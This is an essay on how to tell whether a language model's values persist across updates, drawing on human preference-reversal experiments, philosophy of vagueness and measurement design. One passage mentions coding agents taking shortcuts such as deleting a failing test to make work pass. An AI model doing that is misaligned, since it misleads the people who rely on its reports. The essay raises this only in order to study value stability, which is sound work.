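In another of the experiments, 14 students played for real money with a roulette wheel. They made each choice three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. The experimenter then interviewed 11 of them and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after he showed them how he could take their money, and two understood this but kept their answers. As an invented example, suppose a student values the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $4. She is $3 poorer, owns no bet, and should be willing to start again.

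In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, added incentives and let people say they were indifferent, but the reversals remained.

In a later experiment that Slovic describes, only 10% of the reversals involved intransitive preferences, and the other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. Most reversals were therefore failures of stability rather than coherence, much like the disagreements between ratings, choices and free text in language models.

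The effect extends beyond bets to decisions about saving lives. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. So people, like GPT-4o, can have an exchange rate for lives that depends on how it is measured.

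### Orderly prices around an arbitrary start

If the prices people say they would pay depend on the method, they might also depend on something unrelated to the goods. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then stated the most she would pay for each, knowing she might really have to buy one of them.

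The digits are arbitrary, but students with high digits offered far more. The table shows the average offers for two wines, and its last column divides one average by the other.

| Social security digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Rare ÷ average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 | 1.36 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 | 1.55 |
| Middle fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 | 1.44 |
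| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 | 1.59 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | 1.35 |

The offers more than tripled between the lowest and the highest fifth, but students still offered about one and a half times as much for the rare wine as for the average one. More than 95% of them also valued a cordless keyboard more than a trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*. People respond sensibly to differences between goods, but the base level of their valuations is arbitrary.

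Wine has a market price that the students may not have known, so the researchers also used something people could judge fully for themselves. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second sound, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, by about the same proportion, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

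Ariely and colleagues think that a first decision sets a precedent for later ones. If a woman has no fixed price for wine but agrees to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle, she knows she would pay at least as much for a better one. In another experiment that supports this account, students priced three different sounds after hearing a suggested price for each. The suggestions were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for one group, and the reverse for the other. For the third sound, the group that started at 10 cents demanded 45 cents and the group that started at 90 demanded 63, even though the latest suggestion was 90 cents for the first group and 10 cents for the second.

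The size of these effects is in doubt. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices people gave for ordinary goods and none on the prices they gave for lotteries. Preference reversals have persisted despite more determined attempts to remove them, so they are better evidence that people construct preferences. Coherent arbitrariness matters here mainly because it shows how an orderly pattern could arise without settled values.

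A researcher who saw only one student's prices could not tell whether she had entered the room knowing what each bottle was worth to her. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers all her earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, however she made the first one. The student's prices may be coherent because she remembered her earlier choices and kept the later ones consistent with them.

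*Utility Engineering* asked GPT-4o each question in a new conversation, so the model could not have made its answers fit together by remembering earlier ones. In this respect, its coherence is better evidence of a preexisting disposition than a person's coherence in a long interview would be. But the questions all had the same bare format, which could have affected every answer, as the digits affected all of a student's prices. Trhlik and colleagues found something a little like this, with stable rankings but unstable utility ratios.

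The pattern also shows that not every question about whether a person's preferences have stayed the same is well defined. Whether someone still values the rare wine above the average one has an answer regardless of which number she saw first, but whether the rare wine is still worth $38 to her may have no answer until someone specifies that number.

### Do people discover their preferences with practice?

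In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott drew a different conclusion from experiments like these. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Inconsistent answers in a laboratory would then be errors due to inexperience. If this is right, people are a poor counterexample, because whether their values have stayed the same depends on a ranking they had all along.

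Some evidence supports him. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But such penalties give people a reason to become consistent whether or not they discover anything. A student could avoid losing money by sticking to any set of prices that fits her choices.

We could distinguish discovering preferences from merely being consistent by giving people different starting numbers. People who discover preferences they already have should converge on similar values whichever number they saw first, while people who construct preferences and then stick to them should settle near their starting number. Ariely and colleagues tested this with 53 students, who bid against each other in small groups for payments to hear the unpleasant sound. Some groups had first considered hearing it for 10 cents,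 and others for a dollar. For the longest sound, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the dollar groups. Over nine rounds, the market brought people's bids closer to those of others in their group, who had seen the same arbitrary number, but the gap between the two kinds of group did not close.

In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject rational choice theory, but he keeps it because no alternative accomplishes as much. He could also reply that nine rounds are too few, or that people have more practice with groceries than with unpleasant sounds. So people may discover their preferences in familiar matters and construct them in unfamiliar ones, and questions about flood relief in Peru or the shutdown of an AI system are unfamiliar to almost everyone.

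The hypothesis is hard to apply to a model with fixed weights. The model can practise within a conversation, but the results are lost when the conversation ends unless some software stores them. Further training would let it keep the results, but could also create the preferences it seemed to uncover. Researchers could check for this by adapting the test with starting points. They could give copies of one model different arbitrary precedents, then train them all with feedback that rewards only consistency. If the copies ended up with the same ranking, that would suggest the training had uncovered an existing preference. If each copy kept to its own precedent, the training would only have made the arbitrary precedents permanent.

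### Is there a rational agent underneath?

People might have true preferences even if practice never reveals them. Many behavioural economists treat context-dependent choices as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that these economists model a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They assume that the inner agent has consistent preferences, without explaining how it thinks, and attribute every departure from those preferences to the shell.

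One of their examples is an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at $3.12 (the median). Students who had just received the same mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, so the difference seems irrational. But that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and correcting the error would not necessarily reveal a correct price.

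Infante and colleagues accept that true preferences are sometimes uncontroversial. If a household buys the same electricity from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely call that a mistake. We can do so because price ranks the suppliers objectively, whereas there is no objective ranking of a mug and a sum of money.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification they criticize, disputes their account. In *'On the Econ within'*, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful. But *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification can do without an inner agent if we understand rationality as structural (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural (how she reasons). We could then ask which coherent set of preferences best fits what she chooses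 and endorses, without claiming that such a set already exists inside her. This seems a reasonable way to give advice, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Two coherent sets might fit her choices equally well, and it would still be undetermined which one she "really" had last year.

People make the same assumption about models when they say that a model "really" values all lives equally and the forced choice distorts this, or that it really ranks countries and its polite denial hides this. Either claim might be true, but inconsistent answers alone don't show that the model has consistent values underneath. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* explains that economists who infer what people want can either require the inferred preferences to be independent of context or defer to what people choose. A researcher who requires context-independence when fitting a model's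 values has assumed that those values are stable, so the result can't be used as evidence that they are.

If Infante and colleagues are right that people have no hidden ranking, the counterexample becomes stronger. Everyday talk of people keeping their values must then depend on something else, which models might also have.

### Are people more consistent than models?

Comparing models with people seems reasonable, because one study that tested both suggests that people are not far more consistent. Huang and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers matched their choices only somewhat better than models' answers did. The survey of 106 models found that some varied less than any national group, but that result is less useful here. A nation's variation comes mostly from differences between people, so it doesn't show how much one person's answers would vary if she answered repeatedly.

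Psychologists usually measure the stability of people's values by giving them the same questionnaire twice, several weeks apart, and correlating the answers. People return in a different mood, after other conversations, and perhaps with different worries about money, so the retest measures persistence and stability together. They may also remember some of their first answers and repeat them. Giving an unchanged model the same input again doesn't test stability, so a high correlation doesn't mean the same thing for a model as it does for a person.

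Her second visit is more like a model answering after a different conversation. Kovač and colleagues ran this test on older models, some of which were much more stable than others. To compare people fairly with those models, researchers would need to ask each person to chat about chess or grammar before answering, and use the same questionnaire and correlation for both.

### What holds a person's values together?

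Even equal scores would not show that people and models are consistent for the same reason. A person carries each decision into the next situation. If Marta decides on Monday that she was wrong to flatter a colleague, she can act on that on Friday with other people. A model that reaches the same conclusion in one conversation can't use it in another unless someone stores the text or trains on it. Thousands of conversations also run at once on the same weights, and none can draw on what the others decided, so one might settle a conflict in favour of honesty while another settles it in favour of kindness.

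But memory probably explains only part of a person's consistency. Ariely and colleagues found that the arbitrary starting price did not affect how annoying people ranked the sound among other nuisances, such as missing a bus or finding spoiled milk. They suggest that people keep their choices consistent only within a narrow range of similar cases. If so, remembering a price for wine does little to produce a general priority such as honesty. Consistency can also survive without memory. Suppose a man who can no longer form new memories thanks his nurse every morning and asks whether she has eaten. We would say that he is still considerate, although he doesn't remember meeting her before. Something in him reliably produces considerate choices, and a model's weights could play the same role.

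Commitments work differently from memories because they give a person a reason to make the same choice in situations that feel different. If someone has promised her brother not to lie to him, the promise applies at a party as well as at breakfast, and he can remind her of it. A written set of principles in a model's training or standing instructions might have a similar effect. But Gu and colleagues found that models often endorse a principle and choose against it. A model that does this in one conversation also won't face the same user's disappointment in the next unless the product keeps a record.

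A person also has one continuing life, in which her inconsistent preferences can come into conflict. The students in the roulette experiment could see that their prices and choices would cost them money, and most of them changed an answer. A model may also revise an answer when someone points out a contradiction, but the correction and its consequences usually stay within one conversation. And because Marta is the same woman on Monday and Friday, we can simply ask whether her values have changed. With a model, we first have to decide whether we mean a set of weights, a conversation or a character.

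Unlike a person's brain, a model's weights can stay exactly the same for years, but this doesn't make the model's choices more consistent across contexts. Memories, commitments and a continuing life can do this for people by carrying a decision made in one situation into the next.

People also construct preferences, so showing that a model does this, or that its answers depend on the format, isn't enough to show that its values have no identity over time. But the comparison with people doesn't establish that a model's values do stay the same. When a friend says that Marta is still honest, she relies on Marta being honest across meals, jobs and moods, and on there being one Marta. For a model, we have to establish both. If a model chooses honesty in most of the contexts that matter, and we have said whether we mean the weights or the character, asking whether it is still honest makes as much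 sense as asking this about Marta. If its choice between honesty and kindness depends on the task, that choice is more like the price a person would pay for a bottle of wine, which also depends on context.

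## What could count as the same values if preferences depend on context?

If a model's preferences depend on context, each version of the model has a set of rankings instead of a single one, so a tester can't compare two versions just by checking whether one order has changed. There are several reasonable ways to compare the sets, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an update changed the model's values.

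Take the model that serves a publisher as a strict editor and a hobby-writing site as an encouraging coach. The table shows how often it chooses the honest reply over the kind one, with the old weights and after each of three alternative updates. (These numbers are invented.)

| Weights | Default assistant | Strict editor | Encouraging coach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 75% | 90% | 30% |
| New, coach changed | 75% | 90% | 60% |
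| New, coach and editor changed | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| New, coach and default changed | 45% | 90% | 60% |

### Four definitions

Let w₁ be the old weights and w₂ the new ones. Under the strictest definition, two versions have the same values if they have the same *mapping* from contexts to preferences:

P(x ≻ y | w₁, c) = P(x ≻ y | w₂, c) for every x, y and c

The trouble is that we know the answer before we look at any choices. If nobody changes the weights, the equation has to hold, because anything that shifts the model's choices is part of c. If somebody retrains the model, at least one probability will almost certainly move. The definition becomes useful only with a tolerance ε:

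|P(x ≻ y | w₁, c) − P(x ≻ y | w₂, c)| ≤ ε for every x, y and c

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, all three updates count as changes, since each moves at least one figure by 30.

Someone has to choose the tolerance, and differences that are each within it can add up to a large one. If ten updates each lower the share of honest replies by 5 points, every version matches the one before it, but the share falls from 75% to 25%. The sorites paradox has the same structure. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, one more day never turns a child into an adult, yet a person who is 36,500 days old is clearly not a child. The company can avoid this problem by comparing each version with the original instead of the previous one, which would reveal the drift at the third update.

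A second definition keeps only the *core*, the preferences that hold in every context. If C is the set of contexts under consideration, the core is

K(w) = all pairs (x, y) for which P(x ≻ y | w, c) > ½ in every c in C

and two versions have the same values if K(w₁) = K(w₂). This is close to what Marta's friends mean when they call her honest. If the ranking in each context is coherent, the core is coherent too, though it may leave many pairs unranked.

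The core may be empty, as it is for the model whose rankings of three charities in three writing tasks produced a cycle. Adding contexts can shrink the core but never enlarge it, and a single prompt that casts the model as a con artist could remove honesty from it. So C can't include everything a user might type. Even with only five contexts, the core might be small. Trhlik and colleagues found that 76.7% of countries' ranks on individual traits differed significantly between at least two of their five contexts, as did 89.3% of ranks on matters of taste. The core of pairwise preferences is probably larger than these figures suggest, because a country can drop two places and still beat most of the countries it beat before.

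In the editor and coach example, the old core contains no preference between honesty and kindness, because the coach disagrees with the default assistant and the editor. Once the coach chooses honesty 60% of the time, the core gains a preference for honesty over kindness. By this definition the model has acquired a value, although the default assistant and the editor behave as before.

A tester could instead pick one *reference context* c* and require only that the ranking there stays the same:

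R(c*, t₁) = R(c*, t₂)

Scientists do something similar with boiling points. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so they state its boiling point at a standard pressure. This works well because a known law lets us calculate the boiling point at other pressures from that figure. No known law converts a model's ranking in a questionnaire into its ranking in a Reddit post. The bare question is the usual reference, but it is also a context, and an unrepresentative one. Chetvergov and colleagues also tie each of their results to a particular prompt, response format, option order and scoring software, so a complete description of c* would have to include these.

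The last definition uses an *average*. Let π(c) be the share of the total weight given to context c. Then

P̄(x ≻ y | w) = Σ π(c) × P(x ≻ y | w, c)

and two versions have the same values if P̄ is the same for both. If π matches how people use the model, P̄ predicts how often it will choose x over y in service. But the average depends on the mix, as the pooled choices between charities did. The old model chooses honesty 65% of the time if the three contexts count equally, but 78% if 80% of its conversations come from the publisher and 20% from the hobby site.

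The average can also hide opposite shifts. When the company changes both the coach and the editor, one becomes 30 points more honest and the other 30 points less, so their equally weighted average stays at 65%. Chetvergov and colleagues similarly object to averaging a model's ratings, choices and free text because the average doesn't show which task caused a difference.

Here is how the four definitions classify the three updates:

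| What changed | Mapping, within 10 points | Core | Reference context (default assistant) | Average with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coach | Different | Different | Same | Different (65% to 75%) |
| Coach and editor | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| Coach and default | Different | Same | Different | Same |

All of these definitions are defensible. A publisher that only uses the editor has good reason to take it as the reference context, while a regulator who worries about rare failures might reasonably compare the whole mapping. But someone who says only that "the model's values stayed the same" hasn't said which comparison they made.

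### Was there a value to preserve?

A sceptic could say that no definition of "the same values" is right because the old model had no values independent of context. On this view, it had one preference between honesty and kindness as an editor and another as a coach, but no overall preference that an update could preserve or remove. If so, what does the sentence "The model still prefers honesty to kindness" mean?

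Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since Bertrand Russell discussed the sentence "The present king of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence isn't true, but it also seems odd to call it false, as if the king had hair. New World Encyclopedia's *P.F. Strawson* sets out Russell's analysis, which splits the sentence into three claims:

- There is a king of France.
- There is only one.
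- Nothing is a king of France without being bald.

The first claim is false, so Russell counts the whole sentence as false. Strawson rejected this in *On Referring* (1950). In his view, a speaker who talks about the king *presupposes*, or takes for granted, that he exists, rather than asserting it. If the presupposition fails, the statement is neither true nor false.

We can break down "The model's preference between honesty and kindness is the same as in March" in the same way, into the claims that the model had such a preference in March, that it had only one, and that it has the same preference now. With the old weights, the second claim is false because the editor and the coach disagree. So the whole sentence is false on Russell's account and neither true nor false on Strawson's.

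The word "still" carries an assumption, much as "the king" does. "Marta still smokes" and "Marta no longer smokes" both suggest that she used to smoke, so both are misleading if she never did. If a model had no earlier preference for honesty, Strawson's account, extended to such words, makes "The model still prefers honesty" and "The model no longer prefers honesty" neither true nor false. Russell's account makes both false if each includes the claim that the model used to prefer honesty. But it also makes "It is not the case that the model still prefers honesty" true, because this denies only that the model both used to prefer honesty and prefers it now.

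That last sentence could mislead. A reader told it is false that a model's values stayed the same will probably conclude that they changed, when there may have been no single preference to start with. Strawson's verdict avoids this problem, so it seems better for a safety report. Russell might not have objected. Tensmeyer reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell called the use of "false" in such cases "purely a verbal question". Tensmeyer thinks the choice of words reflects a real disagreement, but the disagreement doesn't affect what a tester should do, because on either account more testing can't reveal whether a preference survived if it never existed.

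The sceptic is right about some claims. If a model's answer depends only on the order of the options, the model has no preference between the outcomes even in that context, and GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country may not reflect a real preference either. But "As an editor, the model still prefers honesty to kindness" presupposes only that the model preferred honesty as an editor before, and it clearly did. A preference that holds in every context doesn't depend on choosing a context either. The sceptic's argument therefore works against unrestricted claims about preferences that vary with context, but not against every claim that a preference has stayed the same.

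### True on every reasonable weighting

Even if a model's preferences vary with context, "the model prefers honesty" may be more like "Herbert is bald", said of a man with some hair, than like a remark about the king of France. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, distinguishes truth-value gaps due to vagueness from those due to a failed reference or presupposition. We can close a gap due to vagueness by deciding how to use a word, in a way that extends its meaning without changing it. Although no decision about the word "king" would give France a king, deciding which contexts count, and how much, would settle whether the old model preferred honesty overall.

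Fine illustrates vagueness with an invented word, "nice". Every number above 15 is nice, every number below 13 is not, and the rules don't cover 14. We could complete the rules in different ways, some of which would make 14 nice. He proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. So "20 is nice" is true, "14 is nice" is neither true nor false, and "14 is either nice or not nice" is true, because it is true however we complete the rules. Philosophers call this approach *supervaluationism*.

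For a model, one way to make "overall" precise is to choose a weighting π of the contexts. Some weightings are unreasonable, such as one that gives 99% of the weight to a con-artist role that almost nobody uses. Let Π be the set of admissible weightings, the ones that a sensible person could choose. A claim that the values stayed the same is then

- true if it holds on every weighting in Π,
- false if it fails on every weighting in Π,
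- indeterminate if it holds on some and fails on others.

A tester should use the same weighting both times. If the tester weighted the March results by March traffic and the September results by September traffic, the arrival of many new hobby writers could look like a change in the model's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about words. "A carbon copy of a signature is an autograph or it isn't" is true on every way of making "autograph" precise only if the word has the same meaning both times.

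Suppose the company considers a weighting admissible if the default assistant, the editor and the coach each get between 20% and 60% of the weight. With the old weights, the average share of honest replies is lowest when the coach gets 60%:

0.6 × 30% + 0.2 × 75% + 0.2 × 90% = 51%

So the old model preferred honesty overall on every admissible weighting, though only just. The table shows what we can say after each update.

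| What changed | "It still prefers honesty overall" | "Its average share of honest replies moved by no more than 5 points" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coach | True | False (a rise of 6 to 18 points) |
| Coach and editor | True | Indeterminate (anything from −12 to +12 points) |
| Coach and default | True | Indeterminate (anything from −12 to +12 points) |

The four earlier definitions correspond to different choices of Π. If Π contains a single weighting, we get the average. If that weighting puts all the weight on one context, we get the reference context. If Π contains every weighting, including those that put all the weight on one context, a preference holds under all of them only if it holds in each context, which gives the core. Likewise, the average moves by no more than ε under every weighting only if the preference moves by no more than ε in each context, which gives the mapping with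 a tolerance. People who disagree about the definitions can therefore treat their dispute as one about which weightings are reasonable, and sometimes it won't affect the answer.

Indeterminacy still rules out some claims. Fine describes a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both indeterminate, but "it is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line between the colours makes the blob both. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether a model prefers honesty to kindness overall, but it is false that the model prefers each to the other.

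### Objections to this answer

Admissibility is vague, since a limit of 60% is no more natural than one of 65%. A tester can partly deal with this by reporting where the answer changes. If the default assistant and the editor get equal weight, the old model prefers honesty overall as long as the coach gets less than about 62% of the weight. A reader who thinks the coach deserves 80% can see that, on her view, it isn't even clear that the model preferred honesty in March, so she can't safely say that it "still" does.

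The approach also has a consequence that many philosophers dislike. Suppose a long series of updates gradually lowers the share of honest replies in every context, but faster in some contexts than in others. On any weighting, the average first drops below half at some particular update, so "one of these updates ended the model's preference for honesty" is true. But which update that is depends on the weighting, so no update definitely ended the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that it isn't quite honest to say that there is such a point and then add that there is no sharp threshold. The consequence seems fairly harmless here, because the preference was lost over the series and searching for a single responsible update would be pointless.

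*Epistemicists* hold that vague words have exact limits that we can't know. An epistemicist could say that one weighting is correct but we don't know which. She can defend an exact limit for "child" by appealing to how millions of people use the word, but the phrase "the model's overall preference" has hardly any established use to appeal to. According to the encyclopedia, questions without answers are to be expected in unfamiliar cases, where nobody has yet needed a rule.

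Giving up too early on finding an answer would be worse. The encyclopedia mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, which has an answer because the tail starts where the ribcage ends. A researcher may likewise discover that a model's shifting choices all follow from one priority. Other cases look borderline only because the test was poor. If a model picks honesty in 11 of 20 trials, it may still have a definite preference that more trials would reveal.

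### A broad ranking and an exchange rate

Broad rankings tend to pass this test. Trhlik and colleagues expected models to rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, because earlier work had found this order in many models. If two versions of a model both show that order in every context, then the ranking has stayed the same however the contexts are weighted, so nobody has to choose a weighting.

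Finer rankings are less consistent across contexts. When Trhlik and colleagues compared the two contexts whose rankings differed most, the rankings of world events still correlated at 0.92, averaged over five models, but the rankings of outcomes about human lives correlated at only 0.71. If an update reversed some of these finer preferences in one context but not in another, there would often be no definite answer to whether the model had kept them. We can't tell from their study how often this happens because they tested each model at only one time. They also warn that a model's sensitivity to context may change with further training.

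Exchange rates are even harder to compare. In an invented example, a model's choices treat one life as worth $2 million in a news article and $5 million in a Reddit post. After an update, the figures are $3 million and $4 million. The average dollar value of a life has risen if news articles get more than half the weight, and fallen if Reddit posts do. So there is no definite answer to whether the model now places a higher dollar value on lives, unless somebody can rule out one of these weightings.

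Equal weights don't settle the question either, because the answer depends on whether we average the price of a life or the number of lives that $1 million is worth. The average price is $3.5 million both before and after the update, which suggests that nothing has changed. The average number of lives falls from 0.35 to about 0.29, so by that measure money now buys fewer lives. Both calculations use the same choices and weights, and we can't tell from the model's behaviour which one to use.

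However, an unstable exchange rate can still change by a definite amount. If the price of a life doubled in both tasks, from $2 million to $4 million in one and from $5 million to $10 million in the other, the average price would also double, however we weighted the tasks and whether we averaged dollars per life or lives per dollar. Similarly, if every ticket from Lisbon to Oslo costs 10% more than last year, fares have gone up by 10%.

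A small shift in one direction could be hard to detect. Trhlik and colleagues found that for the most unstable 5% of pairs, the ratio between the two utilities varied between contexts by a factor of about 38 or more, averaged over the five models. This figure probably reflects the arithmetic more than the models' priorities. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, so any outcome that a model considers nearly neutral has a utility close to zero, and dividing by it gives a huge and unstable ratio.

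Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences and values are "only well-defined in the context they were assessed in". This is reasonable for exchange rates but too strict as a general rule. A preference that holds under every admissible weighting is well defined across contexts, and so is a shift that goes in the same direction in every context.

### Do values need something inside?

All these definitions compare preferences, but a value is supposed to explain preferences. Two shopkeepers might both give correct change every day, one because she cares about honesty and the other because he fears bad reviews. They make the same choices for different reasons, so their values differ. Similarly, an update could replace a model of the first kind with one of the second without changing its choices in any tested context.

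How we should describe a model whose preferences vary with context depends on what it takes to have values. *Interpretationists*, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by those states. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe such explanations in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that even very simple creatures could have such beliefs and desires, without being conscious or intelligent.

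On this view, two versions of a model have the same values if the best explanation of each version's choices includes the same values. This handles changes of belief well, because a new belief can explain a new choice without a change in values. It also lets us tell the two shopkeepers apart, as long as we look at cases where no customer could ever find out.

But there may be no single best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions W. V. O. Quine's thesis that any language has indefinitely many equally good translation manuals. Similarly, we could explain a model's choices by one general goal and many beliefs about what each context calls for, or by different goals in different contexts. If both explanations fit equally well, an update might preserve the model's values according to one and change them according to the other. An interpretationist can then say it is true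 that the values stayed the same only if they did so on every equally good explanation, as a supervaluationist does with weightings.

Goldstein and Levinstein think sensitivity to prompts may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies, which have opposite consequences for whether a model's values can stay the same over time.

One reply is that every session produces a new agent. Monday's agent wanted to write you a poem, while Tuesday's wants to beat you at chess and has no interest in poetry. Chalmers takes a related view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. If that is right, an agent's values end with its conversation, and we can say at most that later agents resemble earlier ones. That may be enough for a company, which wants its future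 agents to be honest whether or not they are the same agents.

The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers differ because different users want different things. If so, its values could have stayed the same through every shift described so far. But such a goal could explain almost any answer after the fact, so the explanation needs a test that it could fail. Anthropic's comparison of task rankings was such a test. The tasks that Claude Mythos Preview preferred overlapped only partly with those it judged most helpful, which counts against the simplest version of the idea.

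Agents that write software are a better case for interpretationism, because they break a goal into steps, run tests and try again when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that a user sets the goal and that the agent usually starts each session without memories. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. An agent's wish to fix a particular bug ends when the bug is gone, and we wouldn't call that a change of values. To tell whether values stayed the same, we would want to know whether later agents avoid the same shortcuts, such as deleting a failing test, when they fix other bugs.

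Chalmers avoids deciding whether a model has real desires by speaking of *quasi-desires*, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that interpretationists define desire itself this way, whereas Chalmers stipulates the definition only for quasi-desire. We can therefore ask whether a model has the same quasi-values as before without settling whether it has real ones. Chalmers also accepts that models may lack these states in areas where they are inconsistent, but thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have them. This fits the idea that claims of sameness are true for some preferences and indeterminate for others.

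Realists reply that a good explanation isn't enough. *Representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske also require an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behaviour. For them, the difference between the two shopkeepers exists before anybody tests it. Whether a model's values stayed the same then depends on whether the same kind of internal state still plays the same part. The values could stay the same even if the model's choices changed, for instance because new instructions override the state. They could also change even if every choice stayed the same.

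Realism may give a definite answer where behaviour is consistent with several. If a model has one internal ranking that context only modifies on the way to a response, that ranking is the obvious candidate for its values, and we don't need to weight the contexts. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. But they add that instability is still a problem, because a state that doesn't steadily guide behaviour across prompts may not count as a belief.

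Retraining can also change millions of a model's parameters at once. If the same value requires exactly the same pattern of activity, almost every update destroys it, just as almost every update changes the mapping. If the new state only has to do the same job, a realist still has to study behaviour to identify that job, which includes how the state affects choices in different contexts.

Evidence from models' internal activity doesn't yet settle whether such a ranking exists. Chetvergov and colleagues found that their models' activity encoded the completed decision more clearly once the models had begun to answer than at the end of the prompt. We would expect this if models form preferences while answering, but also if they only keep track of what they have just written. The probes in *Utility Engineering* suggest that a ranking does exist, because they could predict a large model's choices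 from its activity while it read about a single outcome. Neither study followed an internal state through an update.

Others doubt that language models have the relevant states at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that these models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. If models also lacked values in the realist's sense, any claim that their values stayed the same would wrongly presuppose that they had some, however steady their choices were. Claims about their preferences could still be true, because a preference here is only a disposition to choose. If a model used as a writing coach picked the honest reply 30% of the time in March and 60% in September, that change would matter to anyone who showed it a poem, even if the model never valued anything.

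## How can change over time be told apart from variation between contexts?

A tester needs two measurements that differ only in the model, whichever definition of sameness she picks. Otherwise, she could mistake the effect of a new task, format or system prompt for the effect of an update. Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that apparent evidence of a trait may reflect the prompts, the settings or the model version.

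### The same test, given twice

Both versions of the model should answer the same questions, in the same contexts and response formats, at the same temperature and with the same room for reasoning. If another model scores the answers, the tester has to keep that model the same too. Each question needs several wordings, and each wording needs repeated samples. She also has to test many contexts before the company withdraws the old version, because she can't test it in any others afterward.

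She can then divide each answer into parts:

answer = overall average + context + wording + version + (version × context) + other combinations + sampling noise

The version part is the shift that an update causes equally in every context. The version-by-context part covers changes that differ between contexts, such as when an update makes a model blunter about code and gentler about poems.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out a full equation of this kind for tests of language models. It covers the items, the prompt wording, the temperature, the model and repeated calls, along with combinations of two factors. It has no term for time, but a tester can treat two versions as two models and add context as a further factor. In a simplified form, the uncertainty in the average change is then

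variance of the average change = σ²(context)/C + σ²(wording)/W + σ²(sampling)/(C × W × R)

for C contexts, W wordings and R samples of each combination. The first two variances measure how much the change itself differs between contexts and between wordings. Taking more samples reduces only the last term. A tester who asks one wording in one context a thousand times will know that answer very precisely, but will know no more than before about other wordings and contexts.

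The largest source of variance depends on the test. Messing had three language models judge the safety of 141 chatbot responses, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Prompt wording and repeated calls each accounted for less than 0.5%. A company that changed its judge between March and September could therefore mistake the new judge's standards for new values in the model. In creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 33.7% of the variance in fluency to repeated sampling and only 4.2% to the prompt. Two single answers from an unchanged model to the same prompt would therefore often differ in fluency.

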